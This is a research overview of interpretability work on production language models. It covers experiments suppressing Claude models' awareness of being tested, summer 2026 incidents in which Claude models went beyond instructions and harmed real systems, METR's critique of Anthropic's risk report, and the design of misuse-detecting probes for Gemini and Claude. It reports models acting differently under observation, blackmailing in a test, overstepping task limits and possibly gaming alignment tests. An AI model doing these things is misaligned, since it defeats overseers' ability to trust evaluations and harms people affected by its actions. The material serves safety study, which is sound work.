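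In one example, a credit union customer's questions about passing on their accounts hinted at suicidal thoughts. Mythos Preview gently offered details of a crisis line, and in its written reasoning it treated the customer as a real person in distress. The verbalizer described the same conversation as a safety test. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages depend heavily on which tool is used.

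Measuring the representation does not show whether it changes the model's behavior, so researchers suppressed it in an early version of Mythos Preview. They used three vectors, each built from pairs of contrasting prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognize a test with agents that don't. The second contrasted prompts in which someone monitors the output with prompts in which nobody does, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently under observation with agents that don't.

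The researchers subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Above roughly this strength, the model's output began to deteriorate. As a control, they also used vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Subtracting each of the three vectors made the model mention being in a test less often and moderately raised its average misbehavior score. The biggest increase was in cooperation with harmful requests. Deception scores rose only a little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic reports an increase for all three vectors in its summary, but says in its breakdown by type of behavior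 that some had modest or statistically insignificant effects.

For Sonnet 4.5, the clearest figures come from the later Jacobian lens experiment on the blackmail test.

| Model | What the researchers suppressed | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words | Blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs |
| Opus 4.6 | Vectors for awareness of tests, built in much the same way as for Mythos Preview | Modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior |
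| Mythos Preview (early version) | Vectors for tests, monitoring and acting differently when observed | Moderate rise in average misbehavior, mostly in helping with harmful requests |

These results are partly reassuring. If the models had behaved well mostly because they detected a test, suppressing their representation of being tested should have worsened their behavior more. But subtracting a small fixed vector does not completely remove a representation, and the researchers could not subtract more without harming the output. The control vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size makes the model misbehave, but the three test-related vectors may still contain some general wariness. Subtracting them could then make the model less suspicious of users as well as tests, which would matter especially for harmful requests.

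### Higher rates in the later models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests in its text significantly more often than earlier models had. Its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behavior, but thought the trend deserved close attention.

By the time of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic had a more automated procedure, which the blogger cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator with interpretability tools goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several internal states. A transcript scores 6 or higher only if the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored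 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 (September 2026), 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and does not require a connection to a choice. If the 43% is taken literally, then in that share of the audits the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it did. The audits would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

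In cheema's view, Anthropic's wording leaves unclear how common evaluation awareness is, and the card contains almost nothing about the direction or size of its effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. The objection is fair, since the suppression experiments on earlier models were designed to measure that effect. A high rate could be harmless if the model only remarked that the scenario seemed artificial, but serious if awareness led it to refuse something it would otherwise have done. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

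### Release decisions and the 2026 incidents

In the Mythos Preview card, the white-box findings influenced training more clearly than they influenced release. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems its monitoring had found, and believed the reckless behavior was much rarer and milder in the final version. It called the model the best-aligned it had trained, but warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic withheld the model from general release mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, though its safety policy did not require it to do so.

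Anthropic (2026) also corrected part of its safety case soon after publication. On April 10, it updated the accompanying risk assessment to clarify that the adversarial testing of its monitoring system had covered one key component, not the whole system.

Anthropic changed its rating because of how its models behaved outside the company. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Claude models had also reached real systems during other security tests that summer. Anthropic's investigation of those incidents identified two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they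 were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic noted that it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards.

The first of these faults complicates the suppression experiments, which are based on the assumption that a model behaves better when it represents a situation as a test. A model that wrongly treats the real internet as an exercise may behave worse, because it expects its actions to have no consequences. Evaluation awareness could therefore both cause test results to overstate how well a model behaves and make the model more dangerous in real use.

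On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing that summer's incidents. The company had already described changes to its procedures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. Cotra argues that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

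### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case for the new rating. One of its central claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist in the models without Anthropic knowing about it. It supports this with four weaker claims: Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely, and its experience with adversarially designed training processes and the particular training processes it used for these models each make it somewhat unlikely.

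Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of what they were. If the four were independent, together they would cut the odds to one eighty-first. If they all depended on the same tests, and the models recognized those tests, the odds might fall only to a third. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment both depend partly on how models behave when examined. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

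METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026), published on October 20. The evaluators agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

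This is a harsh assessment of the evidence, although it leaves Anthropic's rating unchanged. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

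Anthropic's most concrete response to such doubts was to offer more access, five days before the review appeared. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company gave six METR staff nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. The first agreement with METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Jurkovic and colleagues had started before this arrangement and did not have that access.

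Other companies offer much less to compare. OpenAI's published studies of internals do not appear to cover GPT-5, and Google's published work on Gemini's internals has mostly concerned probes for use in live service. The closest thing to a shared assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate beyond the companies' control.

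## Probes that watch models while they serve users

Google and Anthropic monitor live traffic with probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for one chosen property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Building a probe takes labeled examples of that property but almost no understanding of how the model works. The tools that Anthropic uses to examine a model before release take too much computation to run on every customer conversation. The verbalizer, for instance, writes hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation.

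### What a linear probe computes

The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector *x* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts labeled harmful or harmless and record the activations. They then adjust *w* and *b* until harmful texts give a *p* near 1 and harmless ones a *p* near 0. The model's own weights stay the same.

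Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces the weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1. A request for malicious software gives the activation (3, 1), so the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and *p* is 98%. A question about removing such software gives (1, 2), so the total is −1 and *p* is 27%. If the company flags everything above 90%, it flags only the request for malicious software.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each feature with almost the same formula as a probe, but a probe's direction comes from labeled examples. Researchers therefore know from the start what the probe is supposed to detect, although it may respond to any accidental difference between the two sets of examples. A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

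Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the open model Gemma 3 27B, which it describes as having 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. On those figures, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

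### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student who asks how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, for example, should get an answer.

The team trained its probes on activations from the middle of the network, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be a few words in a large body of code. Training on long inputs multiplied the cost by 22, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short examples and still work on long ones.

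The standard designs failed badly. A linear probe scores each token, and the usual way to judge a whole input is to average those scores. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. In an input of 50 tokens, the average is 0.8, which counts as harmful because it is above zero. In an input of a million tokens containing the same request, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. The averaging probe missed 99.13% of long inputs that contained an attack.

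An attention probe takes a weighted average and computes the weights from the activations, so it can give suspicious tokens more influence. If ten harmful tokens each have 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they make up 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input but only 0.15% in a million-token input. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents dilution, because adding code around a token that scores 8 doesn't lower the maximum. But it causes more false alarms on long inputs. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores high by chance, a harmless 100-token input has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, while a harmless million-token input almost certainly will. One of the team's probes that used the highest score wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

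The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input, computes a weighted average inside each window, and reports the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token *j* and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. If the weights are equal, one stray token scoring 8 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of −0.1, which raises no alarm, but ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 8 give an average of 8. The real probe uses ten sets of weights and scores.

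The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models that they had instructed to read each request and judge it.

| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
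| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. By that measure, the selected probe came close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In Kramár and colleagues' results, a variant of the probe has an error of 2.50%, slightly worse than Flash and Pro, although they write that it beat every language model. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and reached an error of 2.53%.

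A false alarm rate of 0.7% would still be too high for a probe that blocked requests by itself. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, a probe with the selected design's error rates on short inputs would flag about 91 of them and 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model, Flash, judges the rest. Such a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash.

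The work informed the probes that Google has since added to the versions of Gemini that customers use. The published error rates come from test sets and cover only what users send to Gemini, not its replies.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses probes to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier defense ran separate language models over users' messages and Claude's answers, which added about 23% to the computation. In 2025, Anthropic found that reusing Claude's own activations could slightly outperform a separate classifier that required about 25% more computation, while adding the equivalent of one layer.

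Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe checks each token as Claude writes, taking both the request and the answer into account. Checking each token makes training harder because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

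The researchers solved this by weighting each token's share of the training loss by $e^{z}$, where *z* is the probe's current score for that part of the conversation. A token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. So rating the harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that one unusual token would not raise an alarm.

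In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe of this kind did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore uses both scores. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a Haiku-based classifier examines the conversation, and the decision depends on a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

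Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Passed to a language model | About 8%, at the lowest error | About 5.5% |
| Flagged | 0.7% of harmless short requests in tests, by the probe alone | 0.05% of real traffic, by the whole system |
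| Cost | Probe over 10,000 times cheaper than Flash as a monitor | Whole system about 40 times cheaper than a classifier reading everything |

The two flag rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's was measured after the second check and includes any truly harmful conversations. The earlier version refused 0.38% of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% more computation.

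People who try hard to evade these monitors can sometimes still do so, as both companies' tests confirm.

In February 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was introducing probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible misuse while the model writes, and might block traffic it identified as malicious. Cyber Security News reported six new probes.

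### Why Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, rather than Gemini.

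They took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and disguised some of them. They put harmful requests into jailbreak prompts and turned harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and checked the results on 1,014 similar ones. The main test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with types of disguise that had not appeared in training.

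The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do better on this main test. An ordinary probe can use any of the thousands of numbers in an activation, including ones that predict the label only by accident. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few readable features should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

The linear probe instead generalized better than the probes built on autoencoder features. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training examples and similar ones, and 0.999 on the new ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training examples and the similar ones but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Giving the autoencoders extra training on conversations closed only about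 half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its score dropped by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of examples but by 0.048 on new ones. They also suspected that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly.

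This result differs from Anthropic's small comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which features usually steered the model better than directions built from one or two examples. Directions built from thousands of labeled examples are a much stronger baseline. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for features in detecting misuse related to biology. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) ran a broader comparison and found that autoencoder probes did not reliably beat simple alternatives.

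The autoencoders did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference that any probe could have exploited. The researchers corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues that such comparisons may underestimate autoencoder probes because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. That is a weak objection to Google DeepMind's experiment, which tested on unfamiliar data. Later evidence has also been unfavorable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of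 the variance.

Smith and colleagues stressed that their own experiment alone would not have changed the team's direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results on different tasks, and the few successes seemed narrow. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and the linear probe's strong results suggested that such probes could monitor commercial models with little compute. The Gemini paper followed ten months later.

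Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, draws a general rule from this experience. The team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but could not say what a smaller error would make possible. It now starts from a practical goal, chooses a proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with Anthropic's pre-release check of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

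Measurable tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still fail to detect real deception. Requiring measurable tasks may also discourage research whose uses nobody can foresee. The team replies that full reverse-engineering remains one reasonable bet among several, but that its supporters should also judge it by practical results.

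### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Researchers who replied to the March 2025 post objected that the test favored probes, because a probe is trained to detect a concept that people have already chosen and labeled, while an autoencoder is used to find whatever the model represents. One researcher called unsupervised learning, which works without labels, "the only way to actually learn something new."

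Another compared the problem to a general commanding foreign troops who have a slightly different idea of honor. The general has to understand their idea to predict what they will do. Similarly, a model's concept of harm may differ from a benchmark's, and a probe trained on the benchmark's labels would not reveal the difference.

Several findings from Claude and GPT-4o support the objection. Probably no one would have trained a probe to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a user as a native Russian speaker, yet that clue led to the faulty training data. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature by ranking millions of candidates, without first guessing that such a persona existed. Google DeepMind accepts the point and still considers autoencoders a strong tool for discovery, but it recommends building a labeled dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

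Marks, who had worked on the Claude variant with the hidden goal, raised a different objection. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to sort texts and never examine the direction it finds. By that standard, the Gemini and Claude probes are efficient safety filters that take activations as input, and their success does not show that anyone understands the models better.

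Marks also thought that interpretability would be most valuable where nobody can collect the right examples. For example, a model might tell users what it believes is true, or what it expects them to believe. When the two agree, the model gives the same answer either way, so a probe trained on labels based on those answers cannot learn to tell the two motives apart. Another researcher doubted that this would often matter in practice, since developers could put as much effort into creating better examples as into interpretability. Experts can write such examples for cyberattacks and weapons, but to write them for a model's motives, they would first need to know which motive lay behind each answer.

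## Which models were studied, and how long after release

A study is most useful to customers while they can still use the model, and most directly relevant to the risks of advanced AI when it examines the flagship, the strongest model the developer offers. The table gives the dates of the main studies of production models. The release lag is the time from the model's release to the study's publication, and the last column shows how much of the model's time on sale had passed by then.

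| Model (place in its family) | Released | Study published | Lag in days | Flagship that day | Retirement | Share of service life passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (top) | Mar 14, 2023 | Jun 6, 2024 | 450 | GPT-4o | Oct 23, 2026 | 34% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (middle) | Mar 4, 2024 | May 21, 2024 | 78 | Claude 3 Opus | Jul 21, 2025 | 15% |
| GPT-4o (top) | May 13, 2024 | June 2025 | about 400 | o3 | Jan 14, 2027 | about 41% |
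| Claude 3.5 Haiku (smallest) | Oct 22, 2024 | Mar 27, 2025 | 156 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 19, 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (largest) | Aug 5, 2025 | Oct 29, 2025 | 85 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Aug 5, 2026 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (middle) | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 (system card) | 0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 30, 2026 | 0% |
| | | Apr 2, 2026 (emotion concepts) | 185 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 43% |
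| | | Jul 6, 2026 (Jacobian lens) | 280 | Claude Mythos 5 | | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (largest) | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2026 (system card) | 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2027, at the earliest | 0% |
| | | May 7, 2026 (natural language autoencoders) | 91 | Claude Mythos Preview | | 25% at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview (above Opus) | Apr 7, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026 (system card) | 0 | Claude Mythos Preview | no date yet | 0% |
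| Claude Mythos 5.2 (above Opus) | Nov 9, 2026 | Nov 9, 2026 (system card) | 0 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Nov 9, 2027, at the earliest | 0% |

The study of Claude 3 Sonnet came out on May 21, 2024, 78 days after the model's release. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet 504 days after release, so the study appeared about 15% of the way through the model's deployment. The study of GPT-4 came out on June 6, 2024, 450 days after that model's release.

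The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and apply to developers who use the models through the companies' APIs. OpenAI sold several dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the table uses the last retirement date for each model. OpenAI shut down the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 earlier, on March 26, 2026. If its researchers studied that version, 41% of its service life had passed, not 34%.

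The date in a model's name is not always its release date. Claude 3 Sonnet's full name contains February 29, 2024, but Templeton and colleagues give March 4 as the day of release. Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date for its recent models exactly one year after release, so Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, will stay available until at least November 9, 2027. Opus 4.6's earliest retirement date likewise confirms that it was released on February 5, 2026.

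Two entries in the flagship column are debatable. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as OpenAI's flagship only 24 days before the GPT-4 study appeared, so the researchers probably did most of their work while a version of GPT-4 was still the company's strongest model. In October 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 belonged to the larger and more expensive class, but Sonnet 4.5, released a month earlier, was better at coding and agentic tasks.

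The word "frontier" doesn't help decide such cases. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Haiku both Anthropic's "lightweight production model" and a frontier model. When they published, Haiku was Anthropic's cheapest current line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far stronger.

By December 5, 2026, customers could no longer use five of the nine models in the table. Retirement affects the developers less, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights. Its researchers reported new experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in May 2026, 77 days after customers lost access. Outsiders can no longer send Haiku text to check findings about what it will write, such as the finding that a different hint leads it to a different cosine. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement and hopes to make old models available again. It gives at least 60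 days' notice before retiring a model, while OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models.

### Work, publication and explanation

The lag in the table is the time from a model's release to the publication of results. The researchers may have finished much earlier, and may have explained their method before or after they published the results. The next table gives the days from release to each of these three events.

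| Study | Work done | Results published | Method explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, Claude 3 Sonnet | by day 78 | day 78 | 152 days before release |
| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | by day 156 | day 156 | day 156 |
| Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | in draft by about day 240 | day 280 | day 280 |
| Verbalizer, Claude Opus 4.6 | partly before release | day 0 | day 91 |
| Verbalizer, Claude Mythos Preview | before release | day 0 | day 30 |

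The publication date is only the latest date by which the researchers could have done the work. Dehaene and Naccache were discussing a draft of the Jacobian lens paper with Anthropic in late May 2026, more than a month before it appeared, and they marked the passages of their commentary about findings made after its first draft. At least five weeks of the 280 days therefore went into review, revision and further experiments.

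Anthropic described sparse autoencoders in October 2023, before it released Claude 3 Sonnet, so readers of the May 2024 paper on that model could judge the results against a published procedure. Anthropic used the verbalizer before publishing its full method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they first investigated the Russian answers and the rigged calculator during the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. They published the full method in May 2026. For three months, readers of Anthropic's system cards could see what the verbalizer had written about a model but had no full account of how Anthropic had trained the verbalizer or how often it invents details. The delay was short by the standards of academic publishing, but during it Anthropic released Mythos Preview and cited the verbalizer as evidence.

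Publishing on release day also has a drawback, because the examinations published that day rely partly on earlier snapshots that differ slightly from the released model. Templeton and colleagues reported on the released weights, but 78 days after release.

The times in the table start from the day a developer offers a model to customers, but employees may use it sooner. Anthropic staff got access to Mythos Preview 42 days before the company published the model's system card.

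### Why smaller models came first

Templeton and colleagues note that training autoencoders takes more compute for larger models. They add that the method could have failed on a large model because of practical engineering problems or more fundamental differences in how large models operate. A middle-sized model was therefore a sensible place to start. OpenAI likewise expected that an autoencoder for a model like GPT-4 might have to be very large.

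The cost rises much faster for attribution graphs, because each feature of a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output vector for every layer it can write to. In a model with *L* layers, a feature in the first layer has *L* such vectors and a feature in the last layer has one. If the features are spread evenly, the average is (L + 1)/2, so for *F* features and vectors of *D* numbers,

$$\text{output weights} = F \times \frac{L+1}{2} \times D$$

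The transcoder for the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used for most of their tests needs an average of 9.5 output vectors per feature. Anthropic has not published the size of its Claude models, but for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, the average would be 48.5. With 30 million features, the number Anthropic used for Haiku, a transcoder for GPT-3 would have about 18 trillion output weights, roughly 100 times as many weights as GPT-3 itself. A sparse autoencoder with the same number of features on one layer of GPT-3 would have about 370 billion. Researchers can reduce the transcoder's total by limiting the layers each feature writes to, but the difference explains why Anthropic used the most detailed method on its smallest model and the autoencoder on a middle-sized one.

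Secrecy probably also influenced the choice of a smaller model, although no developer gives it as the reason. A detailed study of a flagship model would reveal more information that competitors could use. Some of the developers' researchers instead publish studies of open models, which outsiders can check. Shone and Dunlap did this with Llama under an Anthropic fellowship program, and Google DeepMind did it with Gemma.

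### How researchers reached the flagships

Studying flagship models became feasible in 2025, mainly through methods that do not need a new dictionary of features for every layer. Finding a concept vector, for example, takes only a few runs of the model. In October 2025, Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reported on a study that used this method to test introspection in models up to Opus 4.1. The experiment was partly inspired by the work on Claude 3 Sonnet a year and a half earlier. By October 2025, Anthropic had also used vectors to suppress Sonnet 4.5's representation of being in a test, and had published the results on the day it released the model.

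The other methods also grow slowly with the size of the model. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is one square table of numbers per layer. For a model the size of GPT-3, that would be about 151 million numbers per layer and 14 billion in all, or 8% of the model's weights. A natural language autoencoder takes more compute, but its two networks, a full copy and a partial copy of the model, are together always less than twice the model's size. Anthropic had a verbalizer ready for Opus 4.6 before its release and another for Mythos Preview.

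Sparse autoencoders reached a flagship too, with Mythos Preview, nearly two years after the study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

The change came from the system cards, and research papers are not appearing sooner after release. Anthropic's papers on Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 appeared 78, 156, 85, 185 and 91 days after release, with no downward trend. Opus 4.6 was followed by Mythos Preview (61 days later), Mythos 5 (63 days after that), Mythos 5.1 (84 days) and Mythos 5.2 (69 days). The average gap between these flagships, 69 days, is shorter than the shortest lag for a paper. Unless the developer starts work on a paper well before a flagship's release, the company will usually offer a stronger model by the time the paper appears.

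Attribution graphs are the one method for which no full study of a flagship model appears to have been published. Anthropic's interpretability posts between March 2025 and July 2026 include an extension of the graphs to attention patterns and a study of how transcoders can go wrong, but the only detailed attribution-graph case studies of a production model are still those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one graph on Opus 4.6 to check what the verbalizer had suggested about the rigged calculator. This shows that Anthropic can build such graphs for a model of that size, but that graph addressed only one question, far less than the collection of cases for Haiku.

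In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year had turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this research requires the newest models. To explain why a model attacked a real system, for example, researchers have to examine that model rather than a cheaper one from the same family. Lindsey adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so text alone reveals less about it than about them. Google DeepMind had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, on December 1, 2025.

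So far, only Anthropic has published studies of this kind on its current flagships. Google's paper on probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared in January 2026, about seven months after that model's stable release. Flash is a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google was already selling the stronger Gemini 3 Pro when the paper appeared. The most recent models named in OpenAI's studies are GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI says it will shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 491 days after its release.

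## How much of each model was understood

By late 2026, Anthropic was publishing findings about the internals of its strongest models on the day it released them. How much its researchers understood depends on what counts as understanding, which can mean at least four things: knowing which concepts the model represents, being able to explain how it computed a particular answer, being able to predict what it will do with untested inputs, or having grounds for ruling out a behavior such as blackmail.

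Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A probe can predict whether an unfamiliar request is an attack even if nobody knows how the model recognizes attacks. A correct account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 does not help predict how it writes poems.

### What each study delivered

| Study | What it delivered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoders | Concepts represented at one layer | Many features had clear meanings, but steering them had side effects nobody predicted |
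| GPT-4, sparse autoencoder | Concepts represented at one layer | Many features had no single meaning |
| GPT-4o, persona features | Concepts, and some prediction | One feature rose before the misalignment score did |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs | How single answers are computed | Swapping Texas for California changed the answer, but each graph covers one prompt |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, line breaks | How one skill is computed, and some prediction | The researchers used their account to make Haiku fail |
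| Later Claude models: concept vectors, natural language autoencoders, Jacobian lens | Concepts represented at a given token | The methods do not trace the steps that produced an activation |
| Claude system cards, white-box tests | Concepts active during misconduct | Suppressing the representation of a test changed behavior, but nobody could suppress all of it |
| Gemini and Claude, probes | Prediction of one chosen property | The probes work on new requests and explain nothing about them |

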